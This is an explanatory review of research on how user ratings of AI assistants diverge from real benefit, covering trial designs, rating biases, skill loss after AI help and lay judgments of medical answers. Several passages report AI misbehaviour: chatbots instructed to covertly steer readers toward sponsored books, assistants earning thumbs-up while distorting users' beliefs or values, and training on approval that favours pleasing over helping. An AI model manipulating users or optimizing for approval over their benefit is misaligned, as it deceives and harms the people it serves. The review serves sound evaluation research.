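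The developers' case shows that the second premise can fail even for experts who have done similar work for years and logged their own times. A person who uses an assistant for something unfamiliar, such as a dispute with a landlord, has far less basis for judging how much it helped.

Luck matters most when a developer learns from individual ratings. Suppose one assistant's advice turns out well for 70% of users and another's for 60%, and everyone rates purely by result. If we pick one user of each at random, there is a 28% chance that only the better assistant's user had a good result and an 18% chance that only the other's did. So when the two ratings differ, they favour the worse assistant 39% of the time. Averages over thousands of users would still rank the assistants correctly, but only if both served similar people. Averaging would not correct for differences between groups such as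 the patients with chronic pain and those in primary care.

The Decision Regret Scale score does not separate patients' views of a decision from their views of its result. A patient whose good decision had an unlucky result can believe both that the decision was wise and that it did them a lot of harm, but the scale averages these two answers with three others. Researchers could report the two answers separately.

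People tend to adjust their opinions to fit what they have already said or done, which psychologists attribute to cognitive dissonance. To guard against this in their first experiment, Yu and colleagues asked one group whether they would use AI for each task and watched a different group choose. The first group said they would use it for 33% of tasks, and the second used it for 47%. Someone who has left a job on a chatbot's advice has a much stronger motive to be consistent, and may insist that the decision was right. Or they may protect themselves by blaming the chatbot for a choice that was mostly their own. The error can go in either direction, so researchers can't simply correct for it.

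Later ratings are most useful for things that people can observe directly but could not have known at first, such as whether the television is 8K or whether the landlord returned the deposit. People's own reports are usually the best evidence of how tiring the work was or how content they are with the result. People are much worse at judging how much difference the help made, because they never saw what would have happened without it.

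Researchers can instead get that difference from random assignment, and ask people only how satisfied they are now or how long the job took. They can't detect the missed deduction from either answer, so someone also has to check the tax forms.

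## Study designs that compare ratings with outcomes

To measure the gap between approval and benefit, researchers need both ratings and outcomes for the same assistance. A trial that records only ratings can show that people prefer assistant X to assistant Y, but not whether X's users ended up better off. If researchers record only outcomes, they may find that Y's users did better, but they can't tell whether a developer relying on ratings would have chosen Y. Combining a ratings study with a separate outcome study doesn't help much if people did different things in each, as with Naveed and Fain's policy discussions and benchmark questions.

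Users' ratings of a result can't replace a separate measure of the outcome. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) examined CoGym, a dataset of people working with AI agents, and found that users who rated the agent highly also tended to rate the outcome highly (a correlation of 0.60). The paper therefore measures quality with an independent marking scheme, which keeps users' opinions of the agent out of the outcome measure.

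### Five designs

The most direct way to estimate a level gap is to ask each person the same rating question twice, once after they get help and again after researchers reveal how things turned out. The investment exercise in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* did this with questions about confidence and satisfaction. Ratings can also change because people have had time to think. To allow for this, researchers can have some participants rate twice without seeing the outcome, then subtract their average change from the average change among those who saw it.

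To find a ranking gap, researchers randomly assign people to different assistants, give everyone the same task, collect ratings before the results are known and score outcomes the same way for each group. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers picked "sponsored" titles at random and instructed some of the chatbots to steer readers towards them. Chatbot users rated the experience more highly than search users did. Everyone could then keep the book or take $1 instead. The share who kept it ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across the groups, with no detectable difference between them. If keeping the book measures benefit, the chatbots earned higher ratings without a detectable gain in benefit, which is not enough to show a ranking gap.

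The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that chatbots had tried to persuade, and by 1.2 points in the search group, a drop that could be due to chance. The two choices resemble ratings taken before and after an outcome, except that participants had learned about the sponsorship but hadn't yet read the book.

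An assistant's reputation can also affect its ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly varied which model 162 people used and which model they were told they were using. People who believed their model was stronger than it was began with a higher opinion of it than people who believed theirs was weaker than it was. After three tasks, the difference was smaller but had not disappeared. The quality of participants' work depended only on the model they actually used. Researchers comparing two assistants should therefore hide the assistants' names from participants.

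In a withdrawal design, everyone takes an unassisted test before and after a practice phase in which only some people get help. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) used this design with logic puzzles and 124 people in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. During the 20-minute practice phase, one group had no help, while two others could give up a small or a larger number of points to reveal the position of an object. To study a gap with this design, researchers would also collect ratings at the end of practice, before anyone sees a final score. With a single assistant, they could find that people liked help that left them less able. To find a ranking gap, they would need a second assistant, because the unassisted group has nothing to rate.

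Benefits to well-being or a career may take longer to appear, so researchers follow people up and compare them with a control group. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK adults and measured their well-being before and after a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and again two to three weeks later. Right after the conversation, participants rated it and said whether they intended to follow the advice. The control group talked to the same model about hobbies, so the trial can show whether personal advice helped people more than a chat about hobbies, but not whether it helped more than no conversation. To estimate a level gap, researchers would have to repeat the original rating question at follow-up.

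Companies can also link ratings from ordinary use to later events, such as a refund or a return visit with the same problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions with the assistant Claude that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used a language model to flag interactions in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Flagged interactions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, but the share was well below average when users had already acted against their values, often with signs of regret. The researchers did not follow users across conversations, so they could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. They also could not know how the same users would have rated a different reply.

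| Design | Level gap | Ranking gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, then outcome, in the same person | Yes | With random assignment to two assistants |
| Random assignment to different assistants | With a second rating after the outcome | Yes |
| Withdrawal of help | With a second rating after the test result | With two assistants, for retained ability |
| Delayed follow-up against a control group | With the same rating question at both times | With two assistants that people rate |
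| Records of real use | With a later rating from the same users | If the company assigned assistants at random |

To estimate an optimization gap, researchers need several versions of an assistant, trained progressively harder on approval, and must measure both approval and benefit for each. Randomly assigning people to versions gives the cleanest comparison. Records collected over time are harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that flagged interactions became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell whether the models, the users or the mix of people leaving ratings had changed.

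### Correlations among one assistant's users

Studies of a single assistant often report whether users who gave higher ratings also did better. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) analysed about 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through recipes and DIY jobs. Users who completed a task gave an average rating of 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.05 for those who never started one. Progress through the task had the strongest correlation with ratings of any feature examined, at 0.26. Users who gave high ratings may have had a better experience with the assistant, but they may also have been better cooks or picked easier recipes.

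Even a perfect correlation of this kind would not show which of two assistants is better. Take two invented tutors whose users' exam marks depend exactly on their ratings:

- tutor X: mark = 60 + 10 × (rating − 4.5), with an average rating of 4.5
- tutor Y: mark = 70 + 10 × (rating − 4.0), with an average rating of 4.0

Among pupils who used the same tutor, whether X or Y, each extra rating point goes with ten more marks. But X has the higher average rating even though its users average 60 marks and Y's average 70. The correlation compares pupils who had the same tutor, whereas a developer choosing between tutors needs to compare the results of using different ones.

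*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared useful explanations with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful. Some satisfaction ratings rose with people's own performance, but people were about equally satisfied with both kinds of explanation, even though they performed very differently with the two.

### Four threats and their remedies

People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 ChatGPT users, lists 78 answers about why people didn't use the thumbs buttons. In 27 of them, the person didn't know about the buttons, and in 21 the person lacked the time or interest. Missing ratings cause little bias if pleased and displeased users are equally likely to leave a rating. Otherwise, they can reverse the ranking of two assistants. Suppose 70% of assistant X's users are pleased, compared with 60% of assistant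 Y's. If X's displeased users are three times as likely to leave a rating as its pleased ones, while all of Y's users are equally likely to leave one, X gets 44% thumbs-up and Y gets 60%.

The remedy is to ask a random sample of users directly and report how many answered for each assistant. Researchers can also calculate how much the missing answers could matter. If 80% of the sample answer and 75% of those who answer are pleased, then between 60% and 80% of the whole sample are pleased, depending on what the rest think.

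Dropping out before the follow-up causes a similar problem, and METR's second trial of AI coding tools probably lost many of the people AI helped most. Luettgau and colleagues paid at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 for the follow-up. About 95% of participants returned, with no sign that any group was more likely to drop out. For a yes-or-no outcome, losing 5% of each group can change the difference between groups by at most about 5 percentage points, while losing 30% could change it by about 30 points, enough to hide or create most plausible effects. Where possible, researchers should get outcomes from existing records, which don't depend on anyone returning.

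A third difficulty is that people who follow advice differ from people who ignore it. They may have been more determined to change before the conversation began. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) addressed a related problem by adjusting for learners' tendency to seek help. Adjustment works only for differences researchers have measured, and determination is hard to measure.

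It is safer to compare everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they followed the advice. Researchers can also randomize something that affects how much people use the help, as Wu and colleagues did with its price. Suppose a lower price raises the share of people who use the help from 40% to 80% and raises the average exam mark by 2. If the price affects marks only by changing who uses the help, and nobody uses it less because it is cheap, the people who used it because of the lower price gained an average of 2 / 0.40 = 5 marks.

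In the puzzle trial, people who had asked for help performed worse once it was removed than people who had not asked. Because participants chose whether to ask, the help itself may not have caused the difference. People randomly assigned to cheap help also performed worse than those assigned to no help, but that difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Asking for a rating may change what people do next. Someone who has just told a researcher they will follow a piece of advice may feel more obliged to do so. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests and found that asking people what they intended to do had a small effect on whether they did it (*d* = 0.24). The true effect may be smaller. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related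 behavior*, found an average effect of 0.06 across 43 trials of health questionnaires and interviews, and no sign of an effect in the six trials with preregistered protocols.

Results from customer surveys are more concerning because the surveys ask about satisfaction. In *The Scope and Persistence of Mere-Measurement Effects*, Dholakia and Morwitz (2002) ran a field experiment with customers of a financial services business. Measuring customers' satisfaction changed what they bought and how likely they were to leave, and the effects were still present a year later. The wording of a survey may matter too. In *Mere Measurement Plus*, customers whose survey began by asking what had gone well spent 8.25% more over the following year than customers whose survey did not. Asking for ratings could similarly change how much people use an AI assistant, and perhaps how much they benefit from it.

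French, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, recommend measuring every group in the same way and using routine records where possible. If being measured affects everyone equally, it won't bias the comparison between groups. When there is strong reason to suspect that it doesn't, researchers can randomize the measurement as well as the treatment. In a study of AI assistants, they could ask a random half of each group for a rating. If Y's users do better than X's by 3 points whether or not they were asked, asking hasn't distorted the comparison. If Y leads by 5 points among those asked and by 1 point among the rest, asking probably has distorted it, provided the groups are large enough to rule out chance. Researchers should compare everyone they asked, including those who didn't answer, with everyone they didn't ask, because people who choose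 to answer may differ from those who don't.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

A correlation of 0.30 between approval and benefit looks weak, since the two measures share only 9% of their variation. But noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people, which researchers can estimate by measuring the same people twice. If ratings have a reliability of 0.60 and the benefit measure has a reliability of 0.50, then:

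corrected correlation = 0.30 / √(0.60 × 0.50) ≈ 0.55

The underlying quantities would then share about 30% of their variation. If a study reports the 0.30 as proof that approval has little to do with benefit, the low figure may mostly reflect poor measurement of both.

This correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a good mood raises both a person's rating and their reported benefit, the observed correlation may already be too high, and the correction inflates it further. The corrected correlation is also imprecise. With 200 people, the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from about 0.17 to 0.42, so the corrected interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.77, even if the reliabilities are exactly right.

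Developers also have to work with the ratings they receive. An underlying correlation of 0.55 doesn't make a single noisy rating more informative. Averaging thousands of ratings removes most of the random noise, but not a bias that the ratings share, such as a tendency to overrate confident answers.

### A three-arm study

Here is how a study could compare two chatbots, X and Y, that help tenants recover a deposit from a landlord:

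1. Recruit 3,000 tenants and record how much money is in dispute.
2. Randomly assign 1,000 to X, 1,000 to Y and 1,000 to no AI. Hide the chatbots' names and give them the same interface.
3. Immediately afterwards, give a random half of each group a one-minute survey. Chatbot users rate the help from 1 to 5, and the others rate how well prepared they feel.
4. Six months later, use payment records to find out how much each tenant recovered.
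5. Ask the chatbot users who gave a rating to rate the help again.

Some tenants in the no-AI group will use a chatbot anyway. The researchers should record this but keep those tenants in their assigned group, because moving them would undo the random assignment. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | X | Y | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean immediate rating | 4.4 | 4.0 | – |
| Mean rating after the outcome | 3.5 | 3.8 | – |
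| Mean amount recovered | £410 | £460 | £430 |

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and the amounts recovered have one of £300, and nobody drops out, the main comparisons are:

- **Approval, X minus Y:** +0.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.52)
- **Benefit, X minus Y:** −£50 (−£76 to −£24)
- **Benefit of Y over no AI:** +£30 (£4 to £56)
- **Benefit of X over no AI:** −£20 (−£46 to £6)

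The first two intervals show a ranking gap, since tenants prefer X but recover more money with Y. They also recover more with Y than with no AI. They may recover less with X than with no AI, but the interval for that difference includes zero, so even 1,000 tenants per group are not enough to be sure.

Ratings fall by 0.9 points for X and 0.2 for Y. Some of the decline could be ordinary drift over six months, because every tenant knows the result by then. But drift that affects both groups equally can't explain why X's ratings fall by 0.7 points more.

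To check whether asking for a rating changed the £50 difference, the researchers can also calculate that difference separately for tenants who got the survey and those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval for the change extends about £53 in either direction, so this check would detect only a large change.

To look for an optimization gap, the researchers would add groups for earlier and later versions of X, each trained more heavily on approval than the one before.

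## Performance after AI help is withdrawn

When someone works with an AI assistant, their score reflects both their own ability and the assistant's. A withdrawal design separates the two by letting only some participants practise with AI and then testing everyone without it.

Comparing the groups' scores on the final test, taken without AI, shows whether AI help reduced people's ability. Suppose people solve 95% of problems with AI and 70% once it is gone. That 25-point fall shows how much the AI was contributing, and it would happen even if the AI had done no harm. If the control group, which practised alone, also scores 70%, the help did not reduce ability, but if it scores 80%, the help left people 10 points behind. Even then, they may not have got worse, because people who practise alone usually improve and those with AI may just have improved less.

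### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, people worked through 12 increasingly hard fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so people could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

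People who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% in the control group (*d* = −0.45, 95% confidence interval −0.69 to −0.22). They also skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11% in the control group, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a loss of persistence.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in how this experiment excluded people. To remove those who could not do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass that check by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. Removing the same share of both groups would have excluded about 44 more people from the AI group. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the rest of the AI group averaged about 75%, and the loss disappears.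 That case is probably too extreme, but the first experiment can't establish a loss on its own.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before anyone had help and basing exclusions on the results. The control group also got a sidebar, with worked solutions they had already seen, and lost it at the same time as the AI group lost the AI. Exclusion rates were similar, at 11.7% and 12.9%. The loss shrank to 6 percentage points, as the AI group solved 71% of problems after losing access and the control group solved 77% (*d* = −0.20, interval −0.36 to −0.03). The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

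In the third experiment, 201 people read pairs of short texts and chose how one author would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without AI, then three more alone. The AI group got 76% of the final questions right, compared with 89% for the control group (*d* = −0.42, interval −0.73 to −0.11). The AI group also skipped more questions (8% against 1%), where a skip included any answer given within five seconds.

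The second experiment gives the most trustworthy estimate of the loss on fraction problems, because it was the largest and had the fairest comparison. The reading result suggests that the loss also occurs outside arithmetic, though its size there is uncertain. All three experiments tested people within minutes of removing the AI, so they can't show whether the loss lasts until the next day.

### Pupils and programmers

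Schools and workplaces offer more realistic tests. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey, in sessions that covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum. All pupils could practise with their notes and textbook. Some also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

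*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that pupils with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group during practice, and those with GPT Tutor did 127% better. On the exam, GPT Base pupils did 17% worse than the control group, while GPT Tutor pupils largely avoided this loss. A school that judged the two programs by practice scores would have thought both were teaching mathematics well.

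Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among working programmers. They gave 52 people up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower (*d* = 0.74) on a 27-point quiz about Trio, which everyone took without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

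The assistant did not make people detectably faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to it. It did help people finish the second program, which all 26 people with AI completed, compared with 22 of the 26 without it.

Online trials of this kind can also have trouble keeping participants from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues had weaker safeguards. They asked people not to use outside help and required answers as fractions to discourage calculators. If some of their control group secretly copied answers during practice, the true loss may be larger than they measured.

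### Smaller losses, and a gain

In the logic-puzzle trial by Wu and colleagues, people could choose to give up points for help. Of the 82 people who could ask, 33 never did. On the final unassisted puzzles, the groups placed about the same number of objects correctly. However, people who had been offered help for fewer points took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had no help and 87 for those offered help for more points. This suggests that offering help for fewer points slowed people somewhat on later puzzles, with little or no loss of accuracy.

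Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI improved students' later work without it. In supervised sessions at an American college, 211 students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group was allowed to use AI, and about two-thirds of that group did. On a test taken alone straight afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points above the control group's 56.3%. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead on new questions, and they also wrote clearer and more relevant essays without AI.

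Some of the gain on the first test may come from cheating. The share of students who broke the test's rules was about 13 percentage points higher in the AI group than in the control group, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for at most about a third of the gain.

Contractor and Reyes also combined their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomized experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. So the loss that Liu, Bastani and their colleagues report is not the usual result when researchers test people after AI help. But the average depends heavily on the kinds of help researchers chose to study. Learners tended to do worse when the AI could do the practice for them and better when it coached them. Many of the coaching systems had safeguards that an ordinary chatbot lacks, so the average is a poor forecast for someone using a chatbot at home.

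All of these people spent about an hour learning or practising something. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined a skill that doctors already had. It compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after Polish clinics introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from about 28% to about 22%.

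This result is worrying because a missed growth can become cancer. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients examined without AI may have been different in the second period, or the doctors may have been busier. A randomized trial is still needed to establish how AI affects professional skills, and this result is a reason to run one.

### Felt and actual learning

Most of these studies recorded little about whether people approved of the help, but an older experiment on teaching shows how to pair people's judgments with a test. In *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) taught Harvard physics students the same material through either a polished lecture or group problem-solving. Students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a test. The students then swapped methods for a second topic. They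 felt they had learned more from the lecture but scored higher after working on the problems. They seem to have mistaken the ease of following a clear lecture for learning.

This is a ranking gap, and a university that chose its teaching by how much students felt they had learned would have chosen the lecture. The AI studies come less close to this model:

| Study | Participants' judgments recorded |
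|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | No rating of the assistant |
| Bastani and colleagues | How much pupils thought they had learned and how well they thought they had done |
| Shen and Tamkin | Enjoyment, learning and difficulty, after the quiz |
| Wu and colleagues | Helpfulness, after the final puzzles, but not analysed |
| Contractor and Reyes | Enjoyment and felt knowledge, before the first test; helpfulness of AI |
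| Budzyń and colleagues | No rating of the AI |

In the Turkish trial, pupils who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, although they did worse on the exam. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better than the control group. Both groups overestimated their results. Judging by these averages, though, their beliefs ranked the two programs in the same order as the exam results, so a school relying on those beliefs would still have chosen GPT Tutor.

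Shen and Tamkin's programmers also judged the direction correctly, as those who had worked without AI reported learning more and did learn more. But they answered after the quiz, when the AI users had just discovered what they didn't know, and they might have answered differently before it. Some AI users wrote that they had felt "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Enjoyment was high in both groups, so nobody could have detected the difference in learning from it.

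For the college students, approval and benefit went together. Those with AI learned more and rated their enjoyment of the task 0.66 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 88% of those who used AI called it helpful. But they didn't notice the extra learning. Just before the first test, the two groups rated their own knowledge almost identically.

At the end of the study, the students also estimated how much AI had changed their score, or would have changed it. Those who had not been allowed to use AI thought it would have added 25 percentage points, while those who had been allowed to use it estimated a gain of 3.8 points, close to the measured 5.1. Using AI seems to have made these students more realistic, whereas in Yu and colleagues' experiments on small tasks it made people slightly worse at judging whether AI was faster.

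The evidence that AI help can reduce later ability is therefore much stronger than the evidence that people approve of the help that reduces it. Liu and colleagues could easily have tested the second claim by adding another assistant that gave only hints and asking participants one question about helpfulness after the last practice problem, before the sidebar disappeared.

### Why unassisted scores fall

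The simplest explanation is that people with AI practised less. Someone who copies the answers to 12 fraction problems gets no practice with fractions. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the median participant with AI ran into one error while coding, and the median participant without it ran into three. Fixing some of the extra errors required understanding how Trio works, which the quiz tested. If missed practice is the whole explanation, a printed answer key would harm later performance just as much. None of these trials included a group with an answer key, which would have settled whether this is true.

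People may also have tried less hard on the final test. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. Skipping problems is an obvious sign of low effort, and the researchers counted skipped problems as wrong. To remove the direct effect of skipping, we can count only attempted problems. In the second fractions experiment, the AI group then solved 79% and the control group 83%. In the reading experiment, they solved 83% and 90%. Skipping therefore accounts for part of each gap, but 4 points and 7 points remain. Some of that could still be due to low effort, since people can answer carelessly instead of skipping.

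Differences in pay may also help explain the mixed results. Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and found losses. Wu and colleagues paid for each puzzle solved and found no loss of accuracy, and Contractor and Reyes gave out lottery tickets for correct answers and found a gain. We would expect this pattern if effort mattered a great deal, but the four studies also differ in task, length and participants, so this is only weak evidence. Randomly offering half of the participants a bonus for the final test would check this directly.

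A third possibility is that suddenly losing a tool disrupts people's performance. The second fractions experiment was designed to rule this out by removing a sidebar from both groups, but it only partly succeeded, because losing three worked examples is less disruptive than losing an AI that can provide every answer. The disruption should wear off, so a test the next day would be more convincing. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI still performed worse later, which a brief disruption would not explain.

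Selection is hardest to deal with when people choose how to use the AI. In the second fractions experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 89% for those who said they had not used the AI. The 24-point gap between the first and last groups may partly reflect differences that existed before anyone used the AI, rather than an effect of asking for answers.

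But the non-users had practised without AI, just like the control group, which solved only 77%, so the AI can't be the reason for the non-users' 12-point lead. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. The easy pretest showed no clear difference between the groups, but about half of all participants got full marks on it, so it could not distinguish competent participants from very good ones.

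A fairer estimate compares the groups as they were randomly assigned. The AI group as a whole did 6 points worse, and 88% of its members used the AI. If access made no difference to those who didn't use it, the average loss among users was 6 / 0.88, or about 7 points. The loss may well be larger for people who only wanted answers, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

### Help that leaves ability intact

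GPT Tutor is the clearest case of a design that reduced the loss, because pupils were assigned to it at random and it ran on the same model as GPT Base. Their practice scores more than doubled, but they did no better on the exam than pupils who had practised with a textbook.

Other designs have improved learning more. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Price may also matter, since people in the puzzle trial who were offered the more expensive help were as fast afterwards as those who had none.

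Evidence on how people use an ordinary chatbot suggests the same thing, although it has the selection problem just described. In the fractions experiment, people who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. Shen and Tamkin sorted their AI users into six patterns of use. The seven people who asked only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%. The first group took 22 minutes, only slightly longer than the second group's 19.5. Two people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%, but that sample is far too small to recommend the method.

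Contractor and Reyes similarly found that students who had AI draft their essays got better marks that day, but the advantage was gone a week later when they wrote alone. Students who used AI mainly to explain things had little advantage in essay marks at first, but seemed to keep more of what they had learned.

Wu and colleagues examined the same question using time spent working alone. Each additional minute of independent work during the 20-minute practice phase was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. The number of requests for help made no difference once they controlled for initial ability. The link with independent work is fragile, since the interval included zero when they also controlled for the price of help.

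Liu and colleagues doubt that tutoring modes and similar features will solve the problem, because people will still be tempted to hand over the work. The Turkish result doesn't really address this concern, because pupils in those classrooms used the program they were given, while a pupil at home who dislikes getting hints can open a different chatbot. A tutoring mode has to be good enough that people choose to keep using it, and a trial that assigns people to it can't test that.

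### When the tool stays available

One objection to testing people without AI is that nobody will take the tool away, so the test may measure a situation that seldom arises. We don't judge accountants by how well they do long division by hand, for example.

People who lose skill by relying on an assistant are often still better off using it. Suppose a bookkeeper gets 80 of every 100 entries right by herself and 95 with an assistant. After a year of using it, she gets only 70 right when she works alone. If *q* is the share of entries she still does alone, she averages 95(1 − *q*) + 70*q*, or 95 − 25*q*, correct entries per 100. This is above her original 80 as long as *q* is below 60%. Even if the assistant is unavailable for half of her work, she averages 82.5.

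The calculation gives every entry equal weight, which is its main weakness. A nurse might work out drug doses by hand only when the computer system fails, but a mistake then could kill someone. In cases like this, unassisted skill is worth keeping even if people rarely use it.

Unassisted skill also matters in settings that ban AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site where nothing stops people from using AI, and linked them to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns are consistent with qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI to support their practice and excluding those who use it as a substitute. The two groups can produce equally good work on the practice site. Exams and job interviews without AI can also expose the difference in their unassisted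 skill.

Some skills are needed to acquire others. A calculator can add fractions, but Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra. This concern applies more to a pupil than to a programmer who needs Trio only once.

The most important exception applies even if the tool is never withdrawn, because someone has to notice when it is wrong. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant makes 10 mistakes in every 100 entries. With her old skill, she catches eight of them and two remain. If she now catches only four, six remain, three times as many. This makes Shen and Tamkin's result troubling, because their AI users fell furthest behind in finding errors, which a person supervising an AI programmer has to do.

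For people who will always have AI, a better test would therefore let them use it. Researchers could plant mistakes in the AI's answers and check whether people who learned the work with AI catch as many as people who learned it without.

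## Lay ratings of health, legal and financial advice compared with its accuracy and results

An assistant's mistakes are hardest to catch in subjects the user never learned. Most people who ask a chatbot about a headache, a parking ticket or an index fund can't check the answer themselves, so they may approve of it whether or not it is right. A correct answer also does them no good if they misunderstand or ignore it. Advice has to pass through four links before it helps anyone:

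- accuracy: the advice is correct
- approval: the user thinks it is good
- uptake: the user understands it and acts on it
- result: the user ends up better off than they would have been without it

Experts can check the accuracy of health, legal and financial advice more easily than that of relationship advice, which often has no agreed right answer. But few studies measure all four links.

### Whether people recognize accurate advice

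*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared the accuracy of medical answers with people's approval of them. The study used 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Both answers sound reasonable to someone who doesn't know what causes the problem.

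Four doctors graded GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten answers without knowing who had written them, and imagined they were the patient.

| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
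| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rated the accurate AI answers above the inaccurate ones on all four questions, but each difference could be due to chance. On trust, the difference was 0.20 points, a *d* of about 0.2. If that difference is real and ratings are normally distributed, a single rating of an accurate answer is higher than a single rating of an inaccurate one about 56% of the time, so one person's approval is very weak evidence that an answer is right.

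The study is weaker evidence against lay judgment than its title suggests. Doctors could grade an answer "maybe" if it was debatable or depended on the patient's situation, and answers with mostly "maybe" grades counted as inaccurate, so some of the "inaccurate" answers may have been vague rather than wrong. The doctors also knew they were grading an AI. Six other doctors, who graded answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the HealthTap doctors. Members of the public who rated the two about equally were therefore not obviously mistaken.

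Participants also found the AI's answers easier to understand, rating the accurate ones 4.58 and the inaccurate ones 4.48, compared with 3.97 for the doctors' answers. Clarity benefits patients because they can't follow advice they don't understand, but it also made the inaccurate answers almost as appealing as the accurate ones.

In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly told people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. Accurate AI answers scored 4.55 for trust with the doctor label and 4.10 with the AI label. This 0.45-point difference is more than twice the difference in trust between accurate and inaccurate answers when people saw no label. The researchers did not detect the same effect of the doctor label for inaccurate answers.

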